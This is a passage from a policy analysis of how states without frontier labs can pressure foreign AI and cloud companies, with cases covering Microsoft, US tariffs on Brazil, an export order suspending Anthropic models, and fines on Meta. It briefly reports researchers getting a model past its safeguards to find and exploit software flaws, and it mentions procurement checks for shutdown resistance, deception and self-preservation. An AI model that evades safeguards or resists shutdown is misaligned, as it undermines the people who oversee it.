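| From a local reseller | Reseller, often with the cloud provider's terms | Reseller and, in less detail, cloud provider | Reseller or cloud provider |
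| Inside other software | Software company | Software company | Software company; the lab or cloud provider can cut off all its customers at once |

### What a reseller can see and do

A reseller knows its customer's address, tax number and bank. Its bills list which cloud services the customer used and how much, and may list the model, but they don't include the prompts or answers. The cloud provider has the same billing data and technical records from its machines, and it may automatically screen prompts for abuse. Microsoft, for example, can keep flagged prompts for its staff to review, although it exempts some approved customers.

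A reseller can suspend a subscription, but an order to one reseller achieves little because the customer can buy from another or directly from the cloud provider. India could reach more customers through its 2026 tax holiday, which requires participating foreign cloud companies to use local resellers. The government could then question or fine a local reseller for each participating company, but the reseller couldn't change how a model answers.

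### The proposal to make cloud providers check customers

Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of computing. These companies would protect models from theft, keep records of customers' use, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers that break the rules.

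Cloud providers already have much of the necessary information because they need it for billing. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data moves in and out. Without reading the customer's code or data, it can use this to estimate how many computing operations the customer runs and, for very large jobs, probably to tell training from inference. If a lab told a regulator that it had trained several small models, but its usage looked like one enormous training run, the provider could report the mismatch.

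Cloud providers can't yet verify everything a regulator might want to know. Heim and colleagues judge that closing a customer's account is highly feasible, but that blocking a particular model is currently impossible without looking at the customer's code or data. Checking which data a lab trained on, or whether it ran a safety test, currently requires the same access. Newer chips can create a protected area that might eventually let a customer prove one such fact while keeping everything else secret.

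A cloud provider can cut off services to a single customer, as Microsoft did in September 2025 when it disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's content. It acted quickly once it had evidence of misuse, but that evidence first came from journalists.

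The proposal would do little to govern the insurer in Mumbai. Heim and colleagues focus on customers that rent enough computing power to build or run frontier models themselves. They leave out services that provide a ready-made model, though they think the same duties could help there. They also warn that a cloud provider may have a financial interest in the lab it is supposed to check, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon does in Anthropic. Some customers might split a training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold.

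### What came of the proposal

The US Commerce Department had proposed part of such a system in January 2024, two months before the paper appeared. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. It would also have made providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. A reseller in Mumbai would have had to investigate its customers' foreign owners, including anyone with at least 25 percent of the company, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

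President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, is based on a copy of the proposal from that March and lists it as not enacted.

Export controls have brought back customer checks. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies in China that receive certain licensed American chips to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use. The November rule on remote access gives data center operators in other countries a similar reason to check their customers.

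Both rules borrow the method described in Heim and colleagues' 2024 paper, but they sort customers mainly by the location of the customer or its parent company. The paper proposes using the method to check whether a customer is building a dangerous model and has followed safety rules.

Heim and colleagues suggested an arrangement that would help allied middle powers. The United States could let cloud providers report a foreign customer to the government of the country where that customer is based, if the two governments share some information. India, for example, would then learn which Indian companies were training large models on American clouds. No such agreement appears to exist.

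### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

A foreign company can cut off office software that a local business depends on, as Microsoft did in a dispute involving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the refiner within days, although India does not recognize EU sanctions.

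Nayara employees lost Outlook email and the messaging service Teams, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also said Microsoft was restricting the company's access to its own data even though it had fully paid for its licenses (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). It turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for communications as a stopgap. The refinery cut production in this period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

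Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. The suit named Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, and the judge formally notified the company of the case on 28 July (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft restored all services two days later, shortly before the hearing was due to begin (Rediff, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara*, 2025).

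Nayara then withdrew its case. *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the judge saw no reason to keep the case open and left the company free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara said the court had decided "in favour of Nayara Energy", according to *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (WorldECR, 2025). But the reported order doesn't address whether Microsoft had a right to suspend the services, so other Indian customers can't rely on the case as a precedent.

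The timing suggests that the lawsuit at least hurried Microsoft. The company had a large Indian business to protect, and its subsidiary was about to have to explain to an Indian judge why a paying customer couldn't open its own files. Microsoft may also have concluded that EU law allowed it to continue serving the customer. Whatever the reason, suing the subsidiary got a response from Microsoft within days. X Brasil, by contrast, told Brazilian authorities that it had no power over Grok.

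The court had an easier task than a regulator who wants a safer model, because Nayara wanted Microsoft to switch an existing service back on, and employees would know at once whether it had. But if Microsoft had refused, the court could not have restored the email itself. It could have fined the subsidiary or seized the subsidiary's money while Nayara went on without its files. A company that uses a foreign AI model to handle claims or customer service takes the same risk, and if its cloud account were closed, it would lose the model along with its other cloud services.

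The European Union, which has no frontier lab either, had more influence than India at first. Its sanctions bind companies registered in its member states and business done on its territory, where Microsoft does a great deal of business. The sanctions led Microsoft, an American company, to cut off a customer in India for several days. A government with a large market can sometimes use a cloud provider to exert influence well beyond its borders, though in this case the EU's influence lasted only until India, which also has a large market, objected.

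### Why banks listen to guidance

A financial regulator can influence how banks use AI without a foreign lab's cooperation. It licenses the banks, inspects them regularly and can ask about their software during inspections. A bank that ignores the regulator's response may face restrictions or, in an extreme case, lose its license.

Schwab and colleagues studied 101 laws, guidelines and strategies, five of which deal with AI in financial services. None of the five creates a legal duty of its own. Even so, the researchers class 15 of the 21 provisions in these documents as enforceable, more than a quarter of the enforceable non-binding provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they covered. Those 15 come from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel.

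These numbers measure the regulators' power better than the banks' behaviour. The study generally counts a recommendation as enforceable if the body that issued it has enforcement powers, and it does not measure whether anyone complied. South Korea's guidelines, for example, call for financial companies to report serious AI incidents immediately, but the guidelines are voluntary and set no penalty for failing to report.

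The evidence is stronger for the UAE. In a 2026 guidance note, its central bank tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The note is formally non-binding, but an expert review for the study found that it works like binding law because institutions that disregard it risk their licenses. An Emirati bank that wants to use a foreign model therefore needs a supplier that will cooperate with the review, or at least provide enough evidence for one.

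India's best-known document on AI in finance has much less force. FREE-AI, published in 2025, is the report of a committee appointed by the central bank, the RBI. It recommends adversarial testing, independent audits, and leniency from supervisors toward institutions that report problems promptly and in good faith. None of its provisions is among the 15, because the committee can advise the RBI but can't give orders to banks.

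The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) 2023 directions on outsourced information technology are binding and can apply when a bank buys a foreign model. They cover services whose failure could seriously disrupt the bank or harm its customers. The contract for such a service must let the bank audit the supplier and let the RBI inspect the supplier and its subcontractors. Although the directions aren't specific to chatbots, a bank would almost certainly have to consider them before using Claude or Gemini for loan approvals.

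### Governments as customers

Governments can also set conditions on their own purchases. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on generative AI, ministries must use check sheets when they procure a system. The supplier must show that the system meets the listed requirements, and officials verify this before release and again after a major model update. Suppliers must also help report incidents.

The guideline is not legally binding, and it applies only to companies that sell to the government. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". A supplier that disagrees can still decline the contract. The supplier may also be a Japanese software company with no control over the foreign model inside its product. The repeated checks could also encourage ministries to keep using an older model, since labs often release several new ones a year.

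The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use a 2026 assessment framework with unusually direct questions about whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. An agency can refuse to buy a system if the answers are worrying, but the lab can still sell it to everyone else.

Public employers can also restrict their staff's use. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told employees not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because the tools could expose confidential documents. The instruction didn't need either company's cooperation and imposed no obligations on them. Its effectiveness depended on employees not entering the same text into AI tools on their own phones.

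### The model stays the same

A bank can obey its supervisor by having staff check a model's answers, keeping customer data out of prompts, or choosing another supplier. These measures don't require the lab to retrain the model, and they don't protect a customer who uses the same model at home.

Sector-specific rules rarely address the evaluation of AI models. Schwab and colleagues count 97 provisions in such rules, covering finance, health, elections and other fields. Of these, 25 apply to AI providers, and only four concern the evaluation of a general-purpose model. Singapore has three of the four and the United Kingdom has one, and none is enforceable.

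Existing reporting channels have a related weakness, because regulators designed them for familiar events such as fraud, data leaks and computer failures. If a model gives thousands of bank customers poor advice about loans but leaks no data, causes no outage and leads to no suspicious transactions, the bank may have no duty to report it. And if ten banks use the same model, each supervisor sees only the problems at the banks it oversees.

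A regulator can still keep a model out of an entire industry. South Korea long required financial companies to separate their internal computer systems from the internet, which prevented most of them from using outside chatbots for their main work. In 2024 the Financial Services Commission began granting exceptions with security conditions. A lab that wanted Korean banks as customers had to wait for the regulator, even though the public could already use ChatGPT.

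### Where financial rules have changed contracts

Google is the clearest example of a frontier lab accepting audit rights because of financial regulation. European banking guidelines that took effect in 2019 require banks to obtain broad audit rights, for themselves and their supervisors, when they outsource critical work. Google grants such rights in its cloud contracts with financial institutions and publishes documents that match its terms to individual regulators' rules, including those of the Reserve Bank of India. A bank that buys Gemini through Google's cloud can therefore get audit rights that ordinary users are not offered. These rights cover the security and operation of the service, but they don't give supervisors a say in how Google trains Gemini.

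OpenAI has also changed where it can store customers' data, though no single rule explains the change. In May 2025 it began letting business customers in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea store their data in their own country, and said this would help them meet local requirements. It announced the same option for the United Kingdom that October, together with a contract to supply ChatGPT to the Ministry of Justice. OpenAI evidently wanted customers that would otherwise have found it difficult to buy its services. The Asian offer covered stored data, and did not necessarily mean that the model would run in the same country.

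The European Union has gone furthest in supervising suppliers directly. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial authorities designate technology companies as critical to the financial system, inspect them and fine them if they refuse to provide information. If a designated company leaves serious risks unresolved, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. European supervisors can therefore examine how Amazon delivers Claude to a bank, but the law gives them no equivalent power to examine how Anthropic built it.

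## What can a company's home government do in response?

If a middle power puts pressure on an American AI company, the American government may soon respond. It can put tariffs on the country's exports, sanction its officials, bargain for limits on its digital rules, or restrict its access to AI models. Since July 2025 it has put tariffs on Brazilian exports and sanctioned Brazilian officials, partly because of how Brazil's courts treat American technology companies.

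### Tariffs and sanctions on Brazil

On 9 July 2025 President Trump threatened a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods. His reasons included a supposed trade deficit and the trial of former president Jair Bolsonaro for allegedly instigating a coup, according to Public Citizen's *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043*. In his letter, Trump also complained about secret court orders to American social media companies. On 30 July he added 40 percentage points to an existing 10 percent tariff, but exempted hundreds of products, including aircraft and orange juice.

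The same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who had suspended X and was now overseeing Bolsonaro's case. The sanctions froze any assets he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. They affected him in Brazil too, because the main card networks are American. Brazilian media reported that a bank blocked his card on one of those networks and offered him a card from Elo, a Brazilian network.

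The trial went ahead, and in September the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison. Washington then eased the pressure. In November, with Americans complaining about food prices, Trump exempted Brazilian coffee, beef and other foods from the extra tariff. In December the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes, two days after Brazil's lower house passed a bill that could shorten Bolsonaro's sentence. Brazil had announced no change to its digital rules.

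The rest of the extra tariff ended in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026) calls its replacement the first major single-country tariff under another law since that ruling.

### The trade case against Brazil's digital rules

That other law, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) impose tariffs on a country whose policies are "unreasonable" and burden or restrict American commerce. A policy can count as unreasonable without breaking any trade agreement, and no international court has to approve the tariff.

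USTR opened its investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025. Its head, Jamieson Greer, said he was looking into "Brazil's attacks on American social media companies", among other practices, according to USTR. USTR's opening notice cited the Brazilian Supreme Court's vote a month earlier to make platforms liable for unlawful posts. In October 2024, a lobby group for American technology companies had already urged the US government to act against several Brazilian measures, including the suspension of X and the data protection law, according to Global Voices' *Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s interests* (2025).

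In its findings of 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) objected to almost every enforcement tool that Brazil had used against X. It objected that Brazilian courts had fined American social media companies, restricted their access to assets, bank accounts and payment systems in Brazil, and in at least one case shut down a site. It also objected that courts had ordered companies to suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide, and forbidden them to tell the owners. The US government could make most of the same complaints if a court used these measures against a chatbot company.

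The findings also covered Pix, the instant-payment system that Brazil's central bank runs. Every financial institution with more than 500,000 accounts must take part. *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil’s Instant Payment System* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) reports that USTR repeated American companies' concerns that the bank favours Pix over competing US services. The central bank replies that Pix increases competition and costs merchants less than other payment methods.

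On 15 July 2026 USTR (2026) announced a 25 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, which took effect a week later and was still in force in early December. It again exempts beef, coffee, orange juice and aircraft (Quartz, 2026). On 25 November Greer proposed narrowing these exemptions with a 10 percent tariff on finished aircraft and a higher duty on sugar, which he said would "help bring Brazil to the table" (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Shares in the aircraft maker Embraer fell about 6 percent (Vargas, *US Proposes 10% Tariff on Brazilian Jets*, 2026). The sugar duty would be $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram on imports above a quota, and the public can comment until 30 December (The Rio Times, *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar*, 2026).

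Brazil's government said the proposed U.S. tariffs were meant to force changes to its rules on Pix and digital trade, and that it would not yield to such threats. It is still negotiating but has not ruled out a World Trade Organization case or tariffs of its own, according to Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026).

Brazil does not appear to have repealed any digital rule in the 17 months since Trump's letter, and it has added several, including the election court's restrictions on chatbots and the February order to X over Grok. The tariffs may still have discouraged officials from proposing more rules, which would be much harder to detect. USTR's findings also cover ethanol, patents, corruption and deforestation, so Brazil could drop every digital rule Washington dislikes and still face a tariff.

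Canada gave in much faster over a tax on large digital companies. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax, just before the first payments were due. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States and Brazil only about an eighth, so Brazil could hold out for longer. Pix is also popular with voters, and President Lula has made defending it a matter of national sovereignty.

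### What trade agreements forbid

The United States has also asked for limits on digital rules in trade agreements. Malaysia signed one on 26 October 2025 while facing American tariffs. Under its terms, Malaysia may not:

- impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, in law or in practice
- discriminate against American digital services or products distributed online
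- make American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business in Malaysia
- make American social media platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund

Malaysia must also let businesses send data across borders with appropriate protections. It agreed to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardize essential American interests.

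Indonesia signed a similar agreement on 19 February 2026. It agreed to recognize American data protection as adequate, which would make it easier for companies to send Indonesians' personal data to the United States. It also agreed not to require American platforms to support Indonesian news publishers, for example by sharing revenue with them.

India has accepted much less. In a February 2026 joint statement, India and the United States promised to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and to negotiate rules later. India had already abolished its 6 percent tax on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025, while preparing for trade talks with Washington. South Korea promised in November 2025 that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers under its digital laws, including its rules on online platforms.

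None of these terms prohibits an AI safety rule that applies equally to every company, but such a rule can still affect mainly American companies. If Malaysia regulated only chatbots with more than 5 million users, for instance, most of the companies covered would probably be American, and the US government could call the rule discriminatory in practice. The source-code clause could also be an obstacle for a regulator that wanted to inspect a model's code before letting the company operate. Testing the chatbot's answers from outside, as ANPD staff did with Grok, would carry much less legal risk because the company would not have to hand anything over.

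The agreements did not prevent the Grok blocks. Malaysia blocked Grok less than three months after signing its agreement, and Indonesia did so about a month before signing its own. Both countries restored access within weeks, so the blocks did little to test how long the US government would tolerate them. It reacted more sharply to the United Kingdom, which was considering action against X over the same images. A State Department official said that "nothing is off the table" if the UK banned X.

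Neither agreement took effect on signing, because the governments first had to notify each other that they had finished their domestic procedures. The day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, which removed much of both countries' reason to accept the terms. Washington is now trying to rebuild that pressure. In November 2026 it proposed Section 301 tariffs of 15 to 40 percent on 14 economies, 12 of them in Asia (Williams, 2026, *US Section 301 Tariffs on Asia Explained, Up to 35%*).

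### The order to Anthropic

The United States can also withdraw the AI itself. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organizations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either version.

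The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic still switched off both models for everyone that day, including Americans, because it could not check users' nationality.

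Businesses that used the models through large cloud platforms lost access too, because the license requirement applied to Anthropic wherever its models ran. Some had built Fable 5 into their daily operations, and their work stopped partway through. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so few were left without any AI.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day after a 19-day interruption. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. The German broadcaster DW reports that the commerce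 secretary, in his letter lifting the controls, said his department could reimpose them if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Washington thus obtained a new safeguard for users everywhere in less than three weeks, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil got no comparable worldwide change from X over Grok. The order also seems to have influenced other companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its newest models only to a small group of partners.

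The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the department had long told companies that using software over the internet did not count as an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the models were off within hours, and a foreign government that depended on them could not have waited for an American court to decide.

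The order shows that Washington could cut off a country's access to a frontier model to punish it for regulating AI, although that was not the order's purpose and no government appears to have done so. Cutting off one country would be easier than cutting off all foreigners, since Anthropic can sort users by location. An order covering only Brazil, for example, could leave everyone else's access intact and would harm the company much less.

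### What losing access would cost a state

*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the order confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Five days after the order, President Emmanuel Macron of France discussed with other G7 leaders and AI executives how trusted partners might regain access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

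A home government that withholds a model can do much more damage than a foreign government that blocks a chatbot. A blocked lab loses one market, and subscriptions in India, one of OpenAI's largest markets by number of users, may supply only about 1 percent of the company's revenue. A country that lost access to the best models could lose part of its cyber defence, and its companies would have to compete with foreign rivals that still had access.

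*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines the risk to cyber defence most closely. It cites a British government finding that over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses first, but they may fall behind if only the attackers have the strongest models.

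A state that lost access to American models could fall back on an open-weight one. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with leading closed models. They turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

| Test of offensive cyber ability, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
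|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Software flaws exploited fully enough to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |

These results probably overstate what a defender would lose by switching to Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the most capable model. Most successful attacks still exploit basic mistakes such as default passwords and outdated software. A poor country would therefore gain more security from fixing these mistakes than from training a model.

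Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states without frontier labs can't realistically build models that keep up with the leaders, and don't need to. They advise important organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and to keep an open-weight model ready on domestic computers. They estimate this computing capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments should store the model's parameters themselves and regularly practise switching to it, because a foreign company hosting an open model can cut off access as easily as a lab can.

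They also recommend negotiating with the US government for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. The United Kingdom has strong researchers and public supercomputers, but it lost access in June like everyone else. They argue that the remaining risk for such a country is mainly diplomatic.

The paper's advice on suppliers also matters for enforcement, although the paper doesn't discuss this. A government whose hospitals and power companies all depend on one American lab will hesitate before fining that lab or blocking its chatbot. If those organizations can switch suppliers within a day, regulators have less to fear from retaliation. The two-supplier plan offers only partial protection, since a country could offend both Washington and Beijing.

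### Why Washington might hold back

The United States would damage its own companies by using this power often. American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and need it to pay for their large investments. Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in *Import Imperatives* that a complete cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He wrote before June 2026, and the labs have since survived a 19-day cut-off, but that one also affected Americans and left older models available. A longer cut-off aimed at an ally would frighten foreign customers much more.

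Leicht also describes a milder possibility. AI companies never have enough computing power, so they can give a country slower service or less capacity and blame a shortage. The affected government would struggle to prove this was deliberate, and other customers would have less reason to leave.

Foreign customers can switch to Chinese models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order sent European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers, and that China offers them cheaper open-weight models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly warns that countries may turn to Chinese AI. The predictions are plausible, but neither think tank says how many customers have switched. The American government shares the concern, since it promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, cloud services and models so that other countries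 don't build on Chinese ones.

Satellite navigation offers a longer record of how allies react. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI would be even less credible, because private companies control the models. But most countries can't afford to train a frontier model, so a worried ally is more likely to buy from someone else than build its own.

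Washington has also shown it will accept commercial damage when it considers the security risk serious enough. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes the current American approach as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide who may use which models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. Even if they are right, a country could go months without the best models before the controls failed.

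A dispute over a chatbot's treatment of children would hardly justify that kind of action. Tariffs are a much more likely response. The United States has used them many times, can raise them in stages, and can aim them at industries with political influence, as it did with Brazilian aircraft. They also hurt American consumers, which is probably why Washington has repeatedly exempted coffee and beef.

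### China's response

China has so far responded to limits on its AI services mostly with verbal protests. When Italy, South Korea, Australia and others restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, China's foreign ministry said governments should not stretch the concept of national security or politicize trade and technology. It also said China never requires companies to collect or store data illegally. When India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, China objected that the ban might break World Trade Organization rules but did not ban Indian products in return.

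That restraint might not last if Chinese AI becomes more important to China's economy. China has punished trading partners severely over other disputes. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China cut group tourism to the country and closed most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the Korean company that provided the land. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models openly. Countries that saved existing models could keep running them but would gradually fall behind.

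## When does a threat to close a market change a company's conduct?

A company that expects its home government to retaliate on its behalf has less reason to fear a foreign block, because the foreign state may back down. It still has to compare the remaining risk with the price of obeying. In a simple model of that comparison, the company complies if

**p(sVT + F) > C + G**

The left side is the loss the company expects if it refuses, and the right side is what it expects compliance to cost:

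- p is the chance that the state acts on its threat
- s is the share of the market's value that the company loses after some users find other routes, such as VPNs
- V is what the market is worth to the company in a year
- T is how many years the block lasts
- F is the fines that the state collects
- C is the cost of complying
- G is the cost of other states copying the demand

Suppose a country is worth $400 million a year to a frontier lab. A six-month block that cut off 60 percent of that value while it lasted would cost the lab $120 million. The state could also collect $20 million in fines. If the lab thinks there is an even chance that the state will impose both, its expected loss is half of $140 million, or $70 million.

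That is enough to make the lab add a $15 million image filter, even if it expects copycat demands to cost another $50 million. It is far too little to make the lab delay a flagship model at a cost of $500 million. Even if the state were certain to act, it would have to keep the block in place for more than two years before the delay cost the lab less than the block.

Ten such states acting together could threaten the lab with an expected loss of $700 million, enough to make it delay the release. But if the lab's home government threatens all ten with tariffs, the lab might put the chance of a block at only 20 percent. The expected loss would then fall to $280 million, and the lab would release its model on time.

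### What the model leaves out

The value of a market is hard to estimate. A lab that loses a country's users frees the computing power they used, and can sell it to other customers when chips are scarce. But users who switch to a rival during a block may never return, and a market that brings in little revenue today may bring in much more in five years.

The model also treats the chance of a block as fixed, although the government and the company can both change it. A government is less likely to block a service that its own voters and businesses depend on. A company can exploit this by threatening to leave the market before it is blocked.

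A company may also comply only in part, by promising more than it delivers, as X appears to have done over Grok, or by withdrawing only the feature that the rule covers. Or it can stop serving the country. Leicht argues that if a country has no profitable industry that uses AI, the cost of meeting its rules could make frontier companies stop offering their full range of products there. Some owners also care about more than money, as Elon Musk seemed to in X's dispute with Brazil.

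### Apple's iPhone 16 in Indonesia

In October 2024 Indonesia banned sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met the country's local content rule. Fortune (2025) gives the required share of local parts as 40 percent, while The Vibes gives it as at least 35 percent. A company could also qualify by investing in the country, but Apple had fallen roughly $15 million short of an earlier investment promise.

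Indonesia rejected Apple's offer of $100 million in November, and Apple then offered $1 billion for a factory making AirTags, its small tracking devices, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia agrees to terms with Apple to lift iPhone sales ban* (2025). The government still kept its ban on iPhone sales in place in January. On 26 February the two sides signed a memorandum that let the government start processing Apple's local-content certificates (Tasyarani, *Indonesia, Apple agree to lift iPhone 16 sales ban*, 2025). Fortune's *Apple tries to end Indonesia’s iPhone ban* (2025) reports that the deal included two plants and a chip research center. The phones went on sale in April, about six months after the ban began.

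Apple eventually offered $1 billion, many times its original shortfall, but compliance cost it less than that because it gets factories in return. According to The Vibes, Apple had no immediate plans to make iPhones in Indonesia. The government won investment and training but not the local phone production that the rule was meant to encourage.

Indonesia could keep its ban on iPhone 16 sales in place for a long time because people who already owned iPhones lost nothing and anyone who needed a new phone could buy another brand. The government also let travelers bring in an iPhone 16 for personal use, while customs officers seized phones meant for sale. Apple therefore had to plan for a long ban that would stop most of its sales of the new model there. A chatbot company has less to fear from a similar ban, because most of its users pay nothing and some of them can get around a block from home.

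### Nigeria's fines on Meta

By 2025, three Nigerian regulators had demanded about $290 million from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The competition and consumer regulator, the FCCPC, imposed the largest penalty, $220 million, in July 2024 after a 38-month investigation with the data protection regulator. A tribunal upheld that penalty in April 2025. The data protection regulator fined Meta another $32.8 million in February 2025, and the advertising regulator demanded the rest.

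The regulators also wanted Meta to change its conduct. The data regulator ordered it to get Nigerians' express consent before using their data for targeted advertising, and to stop sending the data abroad without permission.

Meta told a court that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. More than 51 million Nigerians used Facebook, and 65 percent of the country's internet users relied on social media for work, according to African Business' *Meta’s Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025). The FCCPC replied that leaving would not cancel Meta's liability and complained that Meta had obeyed regulators elsewhere without threatening to exit, Nairametrics (2025) reports. But Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025) reports that Meta had made similar threats in other regions without carrying them out. Facebook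 and Instagram were still running in Nigeria two months after the June 2025 payment deadline.

In October 2025 the data regulator agreed to drop its $32.8 million fine and its specific orders. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, paid the regulator's legal fees and promised to "use its best endeavours" to keep improving its data protection. A data protection lawyer quoted in allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) saw no strong evidence that Meta had noticeably changed how it treats Nigerians' data. The regulator defends the deal as a way to correct breaches without discouraging business, and in June 2026 it launched a two-year privacy program with Meta's support, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

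That same month a federal court in Lagos struck down the advertising regulator's 60 billion naira penalty. The judge found that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. A first appeal against the $220 million penalty failed, and in September Meta was negotiating a settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

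Six private applicants then won an order much like the one the data regulator had given up. On 25 September a Lagos judge told Meta to stop profiling them for advertising without a lawful basis, and gave it eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations complied with the data protection law. The judge awarded the applicants $100,000; they had asked for $200 million (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). Meta can still appeal.

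The model explains much of this outcome. Nigeria's regulators demanded money but did not threaten to block Facebook, so Meta's expected loss was almost entirely fines that its lawyers could delay or reduce. Only Meta threatened to close the service, and a closure would have hurt Nigerians most.

### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an order that led OpenAI to briefly block ChatGPT in the country. The authority then published conditions requiring OpenAI to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, ask users their age, and later propose a stronger age check.

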